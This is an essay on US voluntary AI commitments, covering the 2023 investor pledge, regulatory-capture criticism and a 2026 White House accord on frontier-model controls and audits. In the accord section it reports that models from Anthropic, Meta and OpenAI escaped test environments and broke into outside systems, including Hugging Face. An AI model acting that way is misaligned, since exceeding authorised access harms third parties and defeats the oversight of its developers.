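# Voluntary AI commitments, the charge of capitulation or regulatory capture, and the polarised debate over AI policy

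## What investors promised in 2023, and what critics mean by capitulation

A voluntary AI commitment is a public promise by a company or an investor about how it will build, fund or use artificial intelligence. No law requires it to make or keep the promise. Such promises became prominent in the United States in 2023. That July, US legislators were still gathering information and were not close to passing a national AI law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* (2023). Supporters see voluntary commitments as a way to set standards while lawmakers deliberate. Critics call them a capitulation but disagree about who has capitulated to whom. Some say that the investors and companies who sign surrender to the government and to the largest AI firms. Others say that the government surrenders to the industry when it accepts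 promises in place of laws.

A pledge for investors provoked the first of these complaints. On 14 November 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a US non-profit, published its Voluntary Responsible AI Commitments for Startups and Investors. Dozens of venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, signed the commitments, following the example much larger companies had set four months earlier.

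### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained safety promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined later, according to Morrison Foerster's review of the year.

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies agreed to "red-team" their models by having staff and outside experts attack or misuse them to find out what harm they could do, for example in weapons development or hacking. They would share information about dangers with each other and governments, guard the trained parameters of unreleased models against theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also develop watermarks or similar markers for AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot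 do. The last two promises are looser. The companies would prioritize research on societal risks such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer detection and climate change.

Where a promise concerns particular models, it covers only models more powerful than the best one the company already had. The companies also tied the whole list to the law, saying that they intended to keep their promises until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Morrison Foerster's lawyers could see this going either way. The promises might guide later rules, or they might "forestall regulation", because Congress would feel less hurry if companies were already behaving. (Outside researchers later found gaps in what the companies disclosed about keeping them.)

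In October 2023 President Biden added a compulsory element with an executive order directing the Commerce Department to require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their testing and security measures. The department described the result as voluntary measures "coupled with reporting requirements". Neither the voluntary measures nor the reporting requirements affected most startups, the companies for which RIL wrote its pledge.

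### Who wrote the investor pledge

Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture capital firm General Catalyst, founded RIL with Jon Zieger and Diede van Lamoen. Zieger and van Lamoen were former executives of the payments company Stripe, in which General Catalyst had invested. RIL originally focused on responsible innovation in general rather than AI, and when it announced its charter in June 2022, it promised standards by the end of that year (Responsible Innovation Labs, 2022).

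Work on the AI text began in April 2023. *Overview*, an undated planning document from that summer by Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), lists a core working group of twenty people who met weekly. Three came from General Catalyst, others ran small AI companies, and one was a dean at MIT. The group also included a policy analyst from Anthropic, the chief ethicist of Meta and the chief ethical and human use officer of Salesforce. RIL reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the effort and were contributing to the draft. Anthropic, Meta, Salesforce and OpenAI all signed the 2023 White House commitments. Large AI developers therefore contributed to a text for startups, which supports the critics' case, although a list of participants cannot show whose wording prevailed. RIL's stated goals were to serve startups and investors, to "promote constructive competition", and to inform regulation.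 It planned to issue policy recommendations alongside the practical guide.

The Commerce Department's part was smaller than some early coverage implied. Confino (2023), in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use*, called the project a joint effort of the department and RIL. The department itself confirmed that it had given RIL feedback about its priorities. A senior official repeated this in Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing*, and added that voluntary commitments "can serve as a bridge to regulation". Axios corrected *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) to say that the department worked with RIL on the guidelines but is not part of it.

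Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, a former venture capitalist, came to San Francisco to support the launch. She spoke briefly to the press without taking questions, then joined investors and founders for a closed discussion. According to Government Technology's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles With Federal Backing*, she presented the pledge as an extension of the White House commitments: "We can't just have (those commitments) from the biggest AI companies".

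### What the text asks for

According to Sherry's *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*, investors who sign promise to encourage their portfolio companies to adopt RIL's protocol, a 15-page guide that accompanies the pledge. They also promise to consider the protocol in their due diligence, the checks they make before investing in a company. Almost all the practical work therefore falls to the startup. *Responsible Innovation Lab*, from the newsletter Ben's Bites, gives the five headings in RIL's wording. Sherry describes the startup's steps under each, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler set out in February 2024 what it expected signatories to look for.

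1. "Secure organizational buy-in on responsible AI." The startup brings its main decision-makers together, for instance in a recurring meeting where people from every part of the business discuss how to use AI. The investor looks for a governance structure of this kind, and for founders who share the aims of the pledge.

2. "Foster trust through transparency." The startup should be able to explain how its AI works and why it uses it. RIL suggests a published statement of values and risks, and a "model card" for each new version of a model, which is a short document on how people use the model and what safety tests it has been through. The investor expects the company to spend money on such explanations as well as on the product.

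3. "Forecast AI risks & benefits." Before building, the startup assesses a model's reliability, security, bias and training data, and whether the model fits the company's values. The investor asks to see a clear forecast.

4. "Audit and test to ensure product safety." The startup tests its product regularly, watches for errors, involves people when it uses AI to make decisions, and limits uses beyond those it has stated. The investor looks for detailed test procedures, including red-teaming.

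5. "Make regular and ongoing improvements." The startup repeats its forecasts and tests as the product changes and tells its stakeholders what it has changed. For the investor this means little more than continued encouragement after the money has gone in.

The protocol explains how to act on these headings, with advice on structuring a responsible-AI team, running safety tests and dealing with people outside the company, and pointers to further resources. Gaurab Bansal, RIL's executive director, told Axios that larger companies already had plenty of ways to do this work, but that these were not practical for a young startup.

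### Who checks

The "audit" in the fourth commitment appears to be weaker than the word suggests. Before the launch, Confino reported that signatories would agree to disclose safety evaluations and submit to regular audits. Journalists who covered the finished text instead described startups examining their own products. They mentioned no outside auditor, no duty to report results to Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) or the government, and no penalty for a firm that signs and then does nothing. InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023) said that the standards were not binding and that investors and startups would have to enforce them on themselves, and Government Technology found "no clear enforcement mechanism". RIL does not seem to have made up for this later. Judging by their titles, none of the twelve newsletters it sent between December 2023 and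 August 2025 was a report on whether signatories had kept their commitments.

Bansal hoped that founders would check that investors followed through "and vice versa". He also appealed to self-interest, perhaps with some reason, since business customers want to know how a product works before they buy it. But a venture capital firm typically holds too small a stake to control a company, as Axios pointed out. Even a diligent signatory therefore has limited power after it invests.

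An investor has more power before the deal. Radical Ventures, one of the signatories, includes a clause in its term sheets (which set out the proposed terms of an investment) asking companies to adopt a policy for the ethical use of AI, according to RFK Human Rights. The firm also worked with the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research body, to develop its own framework for assessing startups. The pledge does not require other signatories to include such a clause.

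### How many signed

Most launch reports put the number of signatories at 35, but they count different things. InvestmentNews counted 35 venture capital firms, Axios 35 investors, and Government Technology "35 companies and investor groups". PYMNTS and Venture Daily's *Top VC Firms Unite to Create Protocol* both reported more than 40 venture capital firms without explaining the extra names. The full list on launch day was longer, with more than 35 venture capital firms and more than 15 other organisations. The others included the Ford Foundation, a charity, and Inflection AI, which had already signed the White House commitments. The figure of more than 40 may include some of these other organisations, or firms that signed at the last minute.

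By February 2024 Lowenstein Sandler put the total at over 100, again combining venture capital funds with "others in the technology industry". RIL reported nearly 100 "member firms and advisors" in its tax filing, as it appears in Impala's *RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION LABS INC*. That number can't be used as a count of signatories, because it includes supporters of the 2022 charter who may never have signed anything about AI.

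### Two charges of capitulation

Both groups of critics rely on two terms. The first is self-regulation, which means that an industry sets and enforces its own rules. The investor pledge is a simple example because investors led the drafting of guidelines for themselves and the companies they fund, and left enforcement to the signatories.

Regulatory capture means that a regulated industry influences the rules or the regulators to serve its private interest instead of the public's. For example, the largest AI developers might persuade a legislature to require an expensive licence for every AI product. They could afford it and a startup with three employees could not, so the established firms, or incumbents, would lose a competitor while the public might be no safer. In July 2023, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, accused the largest developers of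 wanting this. He said on a podcast, reported by Fortune (2023), that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel", with a regulatory barrier that only companies with "fleets of lawyers" could cross. Andreessen has his own interest in the matter, because his firm invests in startups.

Andreessen's answer to the investor pledge was "Absolutely not". PYMNTS reported that some founders cancelled meetings with signatories because they believed such statements "contribute to regulatory capture". These critics charge that the investors capitulated by accepting the government's view that AI needs special restraint, and that they are helping to prepare rules that incumbents can bear more easily than startups can. But a person close to RIL had told Confino that the project concentrated on startups so that nobody would write AI rules in favour of the biggest companies. Taneja replied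 to his critics that a company's internal governance is different from regulation.

The signatories disagreed about that difference. "This is not regulation," Ganesh Bell of Insight Partners told Venture Daily. In the same article, Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital said he expected the group's work to eventually produce regulation that protects the public and advances the technology.

The opposite charge is that the government capitulated by accepting an unenforceable promise when it could have passed a law, and that the industry benefits from the absence of rules. These critics also speak of capture. Early reporting on the pledge gives their suspicion some support, since Axios wrote that it was partly about heading off government regulation that some investors feared would hurt their returns.

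Critics who see a surrender to government and incumbents want fewer AI rules, while those who say government has surrendered to industry want binding law. Both charges could be true, because a large company could use a voluntary text to delay strict law for itself while also shaping standards that cost its smaller rivals more. But the two groups disagree about whether the promises will lead to law. A pledge without penalties can burden a startup only so far, through questions from investors whose money it wants, so the first group mostly fears that the promises will become law, as the Commerce official's phrase "bridge to regulation" suggests. The second group expects that the law will never come.

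## The view that the investor pledge gave in to government and large firms

Marc Andreessen gave no reasons for his "Absolutely not", but other critics gave some over the next few days, mostly on X. PYMNTS (2023) reported that founders who pulled out of meetings with signatories thought statements like the pledge "endanger open-source AI research" and help regulatory capture. They were worried about open models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. One chief executive thanked the organisers for a "very helpful list to not accept money from", and Ben's Bites noticed the same joke going round about a "list of VCs to not raise from". Nobody seems to have counted the cancelled meetings, and the list of signatories kept growing.

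Many people doubted that venture capitalists could audit an AI model, and thought the text dwelt on risks to the investors and their backers. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, objected to the fourth commitment, on testing. "It is literally impossible to *ensure* safety of a general purpose model," he wrote, adding that attempts to do so would probably reduce safety.

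The word "capitulation" comes from a post by Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. AI podcast host Nathan Labenz read the post aloud in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Discourse Deranged*. Srinivasan liked many of the signatories but disagreed with "the philosophy of capitulation therein", and he promised to fight "government control over compute" (the computing power used to train and run AI). He was objecting to what he thought would follow the pledge, which itself gave the government no such control.

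### An argument older than the pledge

Investors had been warning for months that safety rules would shelter the largest AI companies. In June 2023 Andreessen wrote of chief executives who stood to profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from competition by startups and open models. In July he compared the debate to Prohibition, as Confino reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (2023). He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the "Baptists", who wanted to ban alcohol because they believed it was ruining America, and big AI companies as the "bootleggers", who stood to get rich by selling it illegally. His firm declined to say which companies he meant.

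Bill Gurley of the venture capital firm Benchmark took up the theme that September in a talk called "2,851 Miles", after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. Mollman's *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (2023) describes the talk. Gurley had his audience shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" and quoted the economist George Stigler, who held that industries generally acquire their own regulation and benefit from it. He then gave the example of Tropos Networks, a wireless company in which Benchmark had invested. Hundreds of mayors hoped to use its technology to offer free wi-fi downtown. According to Gurley, Verizon and Comcast used lobbyists to push protective bills through the Pennsylvania legislature, and similar rules soon spread to other states.

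On AI, Gurley pointed to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had asked the Senate for regulation in May. Gurley accused incumbents of talking down open models because "it's their biggest threat". A remark by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, lends this some support. He said in March 2023 that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping models closed, although he expected open release to look plainly unwise within a few years. Altman told senators that he didn't want to slow startups or open-source efforts, but that they would still need to "comply with things".

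Tropos is a fair example of large companies using a legislature against a small one. But Verizon and Comcast lobbied directly for the laws they wanted, without needing a voluntary pledge to make those laws easier to pass. The case therefore provides little evidence about what a pledge does.

### From a pledge to a norm

Most critics of the investor pledge wrote only a sentence or two about it. Put together, their argument has four steps:

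1. The pledge becomes a norm, which investors expect even of companies that never agreed to it.
2. Lawmakers or courts turn the norm into a binding rule.
3. The rule brings fixed costs, which are the same for a small company as for a large one.
4. Fixed costs favour incumbents over startups, and the rule weighs especially on open models.

The organisers openly wanted to set a norm. Gaurab Bansal of RIL said he hoped to make responsibility "part of the operational norms of company-building", according to Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023). Lowenstein Sandler's *AI Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development* (2024) approvingly described the mechanism the critics feared: signatories could improve safety by "pushing non-signatories in the market to adopt similar self-regulatory approaches". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wanted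 commitments "throughout the ecosystem", according to Government Technology.

A norm of sorts may have formed since. ImpactAlpha's 2026 article *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* reports that nearly three-quarters of venture capitalists in a survey believed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices would do better financially. The survey was part of an 18-month project involving more than 200 funds. However, it measured what investors believe, and according to the article's full title, they now "need to do the work". The pledge may also have had no influence on that belief, since lawsuits over AI harms have given investors separate reasons to hold it. Founders who dislike the norm can still raise money from firms that rejected it, such as Andreessen Horowitz.

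### From a norm to a rule

The critics' case is weakest on this point, but they have some evidence of intent beyond the Commerce official's phrase "bridge to regulation". Bansal told Axios that RIL was spending more time on Capitol Hill.

Erik Torenberg, Labenz's co-host, called the pledge a "Trojan horse" for a body that would first acquire a reputation and then the legal power to decide who may innovate. He argued that social media executives had been apologetic and reasonable towards their critics, and had lost both the moral argument and their freedom from censorship. He also repeated Andreessen's thought experiment in which anyone who wanted to start a website in the 1990s had to register with a governing body first.

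Labenz replied that no such body had existed in the 1990s, and that none existed for AI. He predicted that refusing to make promises would be more likely to bring on heavy regulation than making them. The public wanted government action on AI, he said, and would have little sympathy for an industry that couldn't "even pay lip service to protecting the public". Hemant Taneja's launch statement similarly presented cooperation with Washington as the way to avoid regulation "that slows innovation down". The two sides expected opposite effects from the pledge, and in November 2023 neither could point to a case that showed which was right.

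Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) gave its own account of where the unwelcome bills came from in a September 2025 podcast, *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, blamed alarming Senate testimony by AI chief executives, the Biden executive order, and a decade of well-funded advocacy by effective altruists, a movement much concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. He did not name the investor pledge as a cause. If he is right, Congress and the states would probably have seen much the same bills even if no venture capitalist had signed the pledge.

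A more plausible route is through the courts. As Labenz understood it, product liability law holds manufacturers to the care that is reasonable for experts making similar products. If experts came to accept RIL's protocol as good practice, a court might ask why a startup had ignored it, even without new legislation. Labenz guessed that this was one reason for the hostility, but he cited no case. However, a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* recommends that judges in negligence cases consider whether a defendant took safeguards consistent with best practice for its "industry and company size", and a written standard designed for startups would help a careful startup make that defence.

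### What a rule would cost

Suppose a rule costs every company $500,000 a year in lawyers, testing and paperwork. That equals 10% of the annual budget of a startup with $5 million to spend, but only 0.005% for a company with a budget of $10 billion. The large company would have to pay $1 billion a year to bear the same proportional burden. If the startup has $10 million in the bank and no revenue, the added cost means it runs out of money after about 22 months instead of 24.

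The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on how much of the cost is fixed. If a rule costs a fixed sum F plus a share v of a company's budget B, the burden as a share of the budget is F/B + v. Since v is the same for everyone, the incumbent's whole advantage comes from F. If F is $20,000, the startup pays 0.4% of its budget, which is a nuisance but hardly a barrier. But fixed costs can add up across many laws. If 25 states each had a $20,000 law, the startup would be back to paying $500,000. In *Inside Little Tech*, a16z makes this version of the argument, saying that the "cumulative weight" of compliance falls hardest on small teams.

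Nobody seems to know what F is for actual AI laws. In *The Evidence Gap*, written for a16z, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) discuss lawsuits in which judges must weigh a state law's costs against its benefits. They say the evidence before a judge "rarely contains systematic data on either side". They want legislators to publish a cost estimate with every AI bill, and the Commerce Department to collect anonymous data on compliance costs from companies. Their article does not estimate what any state AI law costs a startup.

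Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, which makes F zero for them. Labenz guessed that the reporting rule in Biden's executive order would affect five to ten companies in its first year. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, says officials often reassure him that a proposal "just applies to three or five companies", but his firm wants many more companies than that to compete at the frontier. But a startup that trains frontier models is no longer a $5 million company. Howard put the cost of training such a model at about $100 million in 2023, and $500,000 is 0.5% of that.

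Perault has a better example in Colorado, where the legislature passed a law that depends on how a company uses AI rather than on the size of its models. A startup must decide whether its use is "high risk", and many startups have no lawyer on staff to do this. If the use is high risk, the startup usually has to write impact assessments and sometimes has to audit its technology for bias. Perault would prefer a law stating plainly that using AI to break the state's anti-discrimination statute is illegal. The fixed-cost argument is strong here, although he does not trace the Colorado law to anything investors signed.

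### Open models and the word "ensure"

The critics' worry about open models goes beyond the cost of compliance. Howard (2023) gave his reasons in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which opposed licences for developers of the most advanced models four months before the pledge. He wrote that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot guarantee that nobody will do harm with it. The only way to prevent misuse, he argued, is to deny people direct access to the model and let them use it through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. A developer who has to guarantee safety therefore cannot release an open model, however much it spends on compliance.

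Howard thought the attempt would reduce safety because employees of a few companies, and anyone able to steal a copy, would keep full access to the most powerful models, while academics and security researchers would lose the chance to study the models and build defences with them. A licensing board would decide who else got full access, which he thought would leave the process open to regulatory capture.

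This is a serious objection to licensing, but it applies less well to the investor pledge. Under its fourth heading, RIL asks startups to "ensure product safety", and most startups make products for particular uses. Howard wanted governments to regulate uses, with safety checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. Labenz's own company, Waymark, uses a language model to write video scripts, and he thought the worst it could produce was something toxic or racist, which Waymark can test for. Testing cannot ensure safety, though, and RIL would have done better to choose another verb. Howard's point applies more strongly to a startup that publishes its own model, because the startup cannot foresee everything people will do with it.

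Interests in open models also don't divide neatly between incumbents and startups. Llama 2, one of the leading open models of 2023, came from Meta, and Andreessen sat on Meta's board. Rules against open release would have hurt one of the largest companies in the industry along with many small ones. More recent campaigns involve a similar mix of interests. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, says that New York's RAISE Act would be "unworkable" for the open-source developers it covers, but the act is aimed at large developers. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* puts more weight on customers, arguing that excessive caution would leave them "reliant on a handful of firms for paywalled services". That could happen even if no startup had to pay for compliance.

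### What the organisers replied

Taneja answered the critics on 15 November, the day after the launch. According to PYMNTS, he defended open source as important for competition and security. He also wanted to keep the best technology out of "anti-democratic hands" without overreacting, and to avoid bad regulation, such as some of the EU's proposals. He partly conceded the concern about regulatory capture, promising to help government hear from founders at all stages and not only from companies with "massive resources and DC presence".

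Taneja's words are sympathetic to the critics' position, and he may well have meant them. But they do not address the main fear, because he did not promise to oppose a law based on RIL's protocol. His distinction between internal governance and regulation would do little to help a startup once such a law had passed.

The organisers' other defence was that their focus on startups would keep AI rules from favouring the biggest companies. Lauren Wagner, an adviser to RIL, told Confino that big companies had whole teams for responsible AI, including "people [who] have PhDs in this", while early-stage companies had none. The critics had started from the same premise about fixed costs, but RIL concluded that it should write one free guide so that each startup didn't have to pay for its own. A good guide would lower F. But in making this defence, the organisers also assumed that rules were coming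 and that the protocol might influence them, which is what the critics feared.

It would have been more convincing if large firms had stayed out of the drafting. Responsible Innovation Labs listed Microsoft-owned LinkedIn and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, in the wider coalition that gave feedback. But the guide is so short and general that it gives incumbents little to exploit.

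### The "little tech" agenda

In July 2024 Andreessen Horowitz turned the argument into a political programme with *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), which uses "Little Tech" to mean startups, as opposed to the incumbents of Big Tech. Andreessen and Horowitz write that incumbents, once startups themselves, now want to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" with "a wall of laws and regulations". They call bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and promise to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, whatever their party. The a16z podcast reduces the case to a comparison between five people in a garage and a company with a thousand-person compliance team. Perault also complains that, in the 2023 White House commitments, a handful of companies negotiated how to build frontier AI with no future startups present.

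a16z has a lot of money at stake in AI policy. Its submission to the federal government, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), describes the firm as "a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers". Karpf (2024) accuses it of self-interest in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*. McCune admits that when he tells lawmakers his firm's interests match the country's, it sounds as if he is "pitching my book". The signatories also have investments to protect. Axios pointed out that investors on both sides had much the same incentives and that declaring their values was also a way to advertise to founders. For example, a founder who dislikes regulation might choose an investor who said "Absolutely not".

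This is a reason to want figures from a source other than a16z, especially for F, where the firm has the strongest interest and there is the least public evidence. It doesn't show that the fixed-cost argument is wrong.

The programme has become less hostile to rules than the reaction of 2023 might suggest. Perault says that "99.9% of people we talk to" think the firm wants no regulation at all, and that they overlook half of its slogan, which is to regulate the use of AI and not its development. The firm now accepts some rules on development too. In its roadmap for Congress, it suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control. It also proposes a compulsory list of "AI model facts" giving each model's developer, release date, purpose, supported languages and terms of use. Less powerful models would be exempt.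 RIL's voluntary model card included some of the same information in 2023.

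## The view that voluntary commitments let industry set its own rules

Critics on the other side object that the companies now write their own rules, apply them and assess the results. They are not much worried about what a rule would cost a startup.

Investors faced this criticism early. In 2023 Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks companies' conduct, examined ten leading venture capital firms that had invested in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). They also examined two accelerators, which give very young companies money and training. They based their criteria on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which ask companies to commit publicly to human rights and to check whether their business harms them. Three of the twelve investors had publicly committed to considering responsible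 technology when they invested. One mentioned human rights explicitly. One said it looked for human rights problems before investing, and one supported its portfolio companies on responsible technology.

Those figures are now out of date, and they measure what firms published rather than what they did. A careful firm that published little would have scored badly. The opposite error matters more for voluntary commitments. Any of the twelve firms could have met the criterion on responsible technology by signing the investor pledge, without changing how it treated startups.

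The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of large technology companies, goes further and argues that companies back narrow rules to head off broader ones. Audit requirements are narrow in this sense, because auditors take the product as given and test whether the company's checks work. A broader rule might ban a use of AI or limit the data a company can collect. In 2023 AI Now argued that audits should not be the main response to harmful AI, because they could entrench the industry's power. AI Now's case rests partly on companies' motives, which are hard to establish. But if it is right, we should expect companies to offer mild measures when stricter ones look likely, and to resist even mild ones when they don't. The events of 2026 allow a rough test of that prediction.

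### The accord of September 2026

By then the argument had moved from investors to the companies that build the most powerful models. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a short agreement at the White House with Elon Musk of xAI, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It followed embarrassing incidents at three of the companies. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which their models reached beyond the test environment.

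The agreement has two names in the press, and a reader could easily take it for two agreements. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI that reproduces much of the text, gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". But both describe the same signatories and the same four layers of controls, down to a clause about models that hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways", and both report the same remark about future laws. It is one document. The second name matches an order Trump signed that day, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes, replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". (Reports also disagree on whether the document has one page or two, apparently because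 the signatures take up a page of their own.)

The four layers are these:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as it wants, during training and after release. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also has to make sure that its models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team, which checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
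3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and oversees the repairs.

Some coverage made this sound compulsory. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, another printing of the ANI report, says the document "mandates" the layers and companies "must" set up the internal team. The signatories wrote that companies "should implement" them. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) is closer to that wording, using "asked" and "urged". Still, the "should" matters less than it might, because the text ends more firmly by saying that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The six signatories have therefore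 made a promise, but nobody has the job of enforcing it.

Mascellino points out that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. It sets no penalty, gives no government agency a role in checking, and does not oblige the companies to publish what their auditors find. It also names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). The companies accepted more outside scrutiny of their controls than in the 2023 White House commitments, but in 2023 they at least promised to publish reports on their major new models.

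Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). It is hard to see how, since a company cannot police a rival whose audits it never sees. He argued more convincingly that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. After a serious accident, a developer would lose customers and face lawsuits, whatever it had signed. OpenAI already faces a class action over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

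Duball also noticed that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, so it would be the natural agency to pursue a company that broke safety promises it had advertised.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued for more than self-regulation before the accord was signed. His essay *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* is about getting AI companies to make decisions in the public interest. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, said that Zuckerberg had drafted the accord. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman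 Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

These critics make one or more of three claims: that companies choose the standard, that companies judge whether they have met it, and that their promise takes the place of a law. A person could accept any one of these and reject the others.

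### Who chose the standard

Khanna's version goes beyond the public evidence. The closest support is Zuckerberg's statement to reporters, reported by Scribner and colleagues, that the leaders had drafted a list of principles, including reviews of internal controls and several layers of auditing. By that account, he was one of the drafters but not the only one. His admission still helps the critics because it means the companies helped write the text that the president then described as binding them.

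Critics have a stronger argument in the accord's wording, which requires "robust" controls but lets the companies decide what robust means. The text names the dangers to watch for but sets no level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or keep it off the market. If two companies each found that their model could help a beginner make a chemical weapon, one could withhold the model and the other could release it with a filter, and both would be following the accord.

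The external audit doesn't supply the missing standard either. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer tests each new model with ten questions about biological weapons and releases it if it refuses eight of them. An auditor can confirm that staff asked all ten questions and counted the refusals correctly, but that assessment doesn't cover whether ten questions are enough or whether two answers are too many. A conscientious auditor might raise these issues anyway, and nothing in the accord forbids that. But an auditor of financial accounts doesn't have to rely on conscience, because accounting standards come from outside the company. This seems to me the best reason to take Wheeler's complaint about scope seriously.

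The vagueness may not last, since the companies agreed to meet regularly and set standards and best practices as models improve. But they would be setting those standards for themselves. Matt Perault made much the same complaint about the 2023 White House commitments, so critics who want fewer rules and those who want more have the same reason to dislike this arrangement.

There is a case for letting developers take the lead, because they know their models best and official standards can become outdated quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology, according to Duball. But the critics are largely right about the choice of standard, because these are reasons to consult the companies and revise the rules often, and they don't explain why nobody else should have to approve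 the result.

### Who does the judging

The six companies in the accord have promised an external assessment and a board committee to receive it, which the signatories of the investor pledge have not. This is a real improvement, and it means the claim that companies judge themselves is only partly true of the accord.

The size of the improvement depends on details the accord leaves open. A company is to "partner with" its auditor, so it presumably chooses and pays the firm that assesses it, and an auditor known for harsh reports may get less work. The reports go to the company's own directors. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so even an independent committee answers to directors he can replace.

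A story that broke on the day of the signing shows why the internal layers are not enough on their own. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings from inside the company months before its models began hacking outside systems. A board committee in direct contact with the employees who saw the problem might have forced the executives to respond, so the episode also supports that part of the accord. But if the committee had sided with the executives, the accord would have given nobody outside the company a right to know.

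Developers sometimes report their own failures, as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all did before the accord. But when companies assess themselves, the public depends on their willingness to share the results.

Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are so complex that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into them. If he is right, the external audit he had just signed up to is of little use, but if such an audit is feasible, a government evaluator could presumably do one too. His administration had been working on a way to vet frontier models before release, but it also made that process voluntary. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and that only a select group of companies that might take part would know the details. Government testing of this kind adds a second judge, but the public cannot tell what a model had to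 do to pass.

### Whether the promise displaced a law

According to the displacement argument, a voluntary commitment relieves the pressure for a law, so the law passes late, in a weaker form, or not at all. This is the most serious of the three claims, because even a weak commitment does little harm if it doesn't displace a law, and critics can welcome it while still campaigning for legislation. The argument succeeds only if a binding rule had some chance of passing and the commitment reduced that chance.

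The events before the accord partly support this view. In May 2026 the White House shelved an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models, though not a licensing system. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had persuaded it to do so. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Politico, said in *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* that Zuckerberg called Trump in mid-August to raise concerns about a proposed national AI regulator.

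Two models for oversight remained under discussion after that. One was a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees the American stockbrokers who fund it. The other was a voluntary ratings scheme like the Motion Picture Association's for films. The Next Web concluded that the White House was now debating how much self-regulation to have, and no longer whether to have any. But the two models are very different. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI regulator modelled on FINRA would have much more power than anything in the accord.

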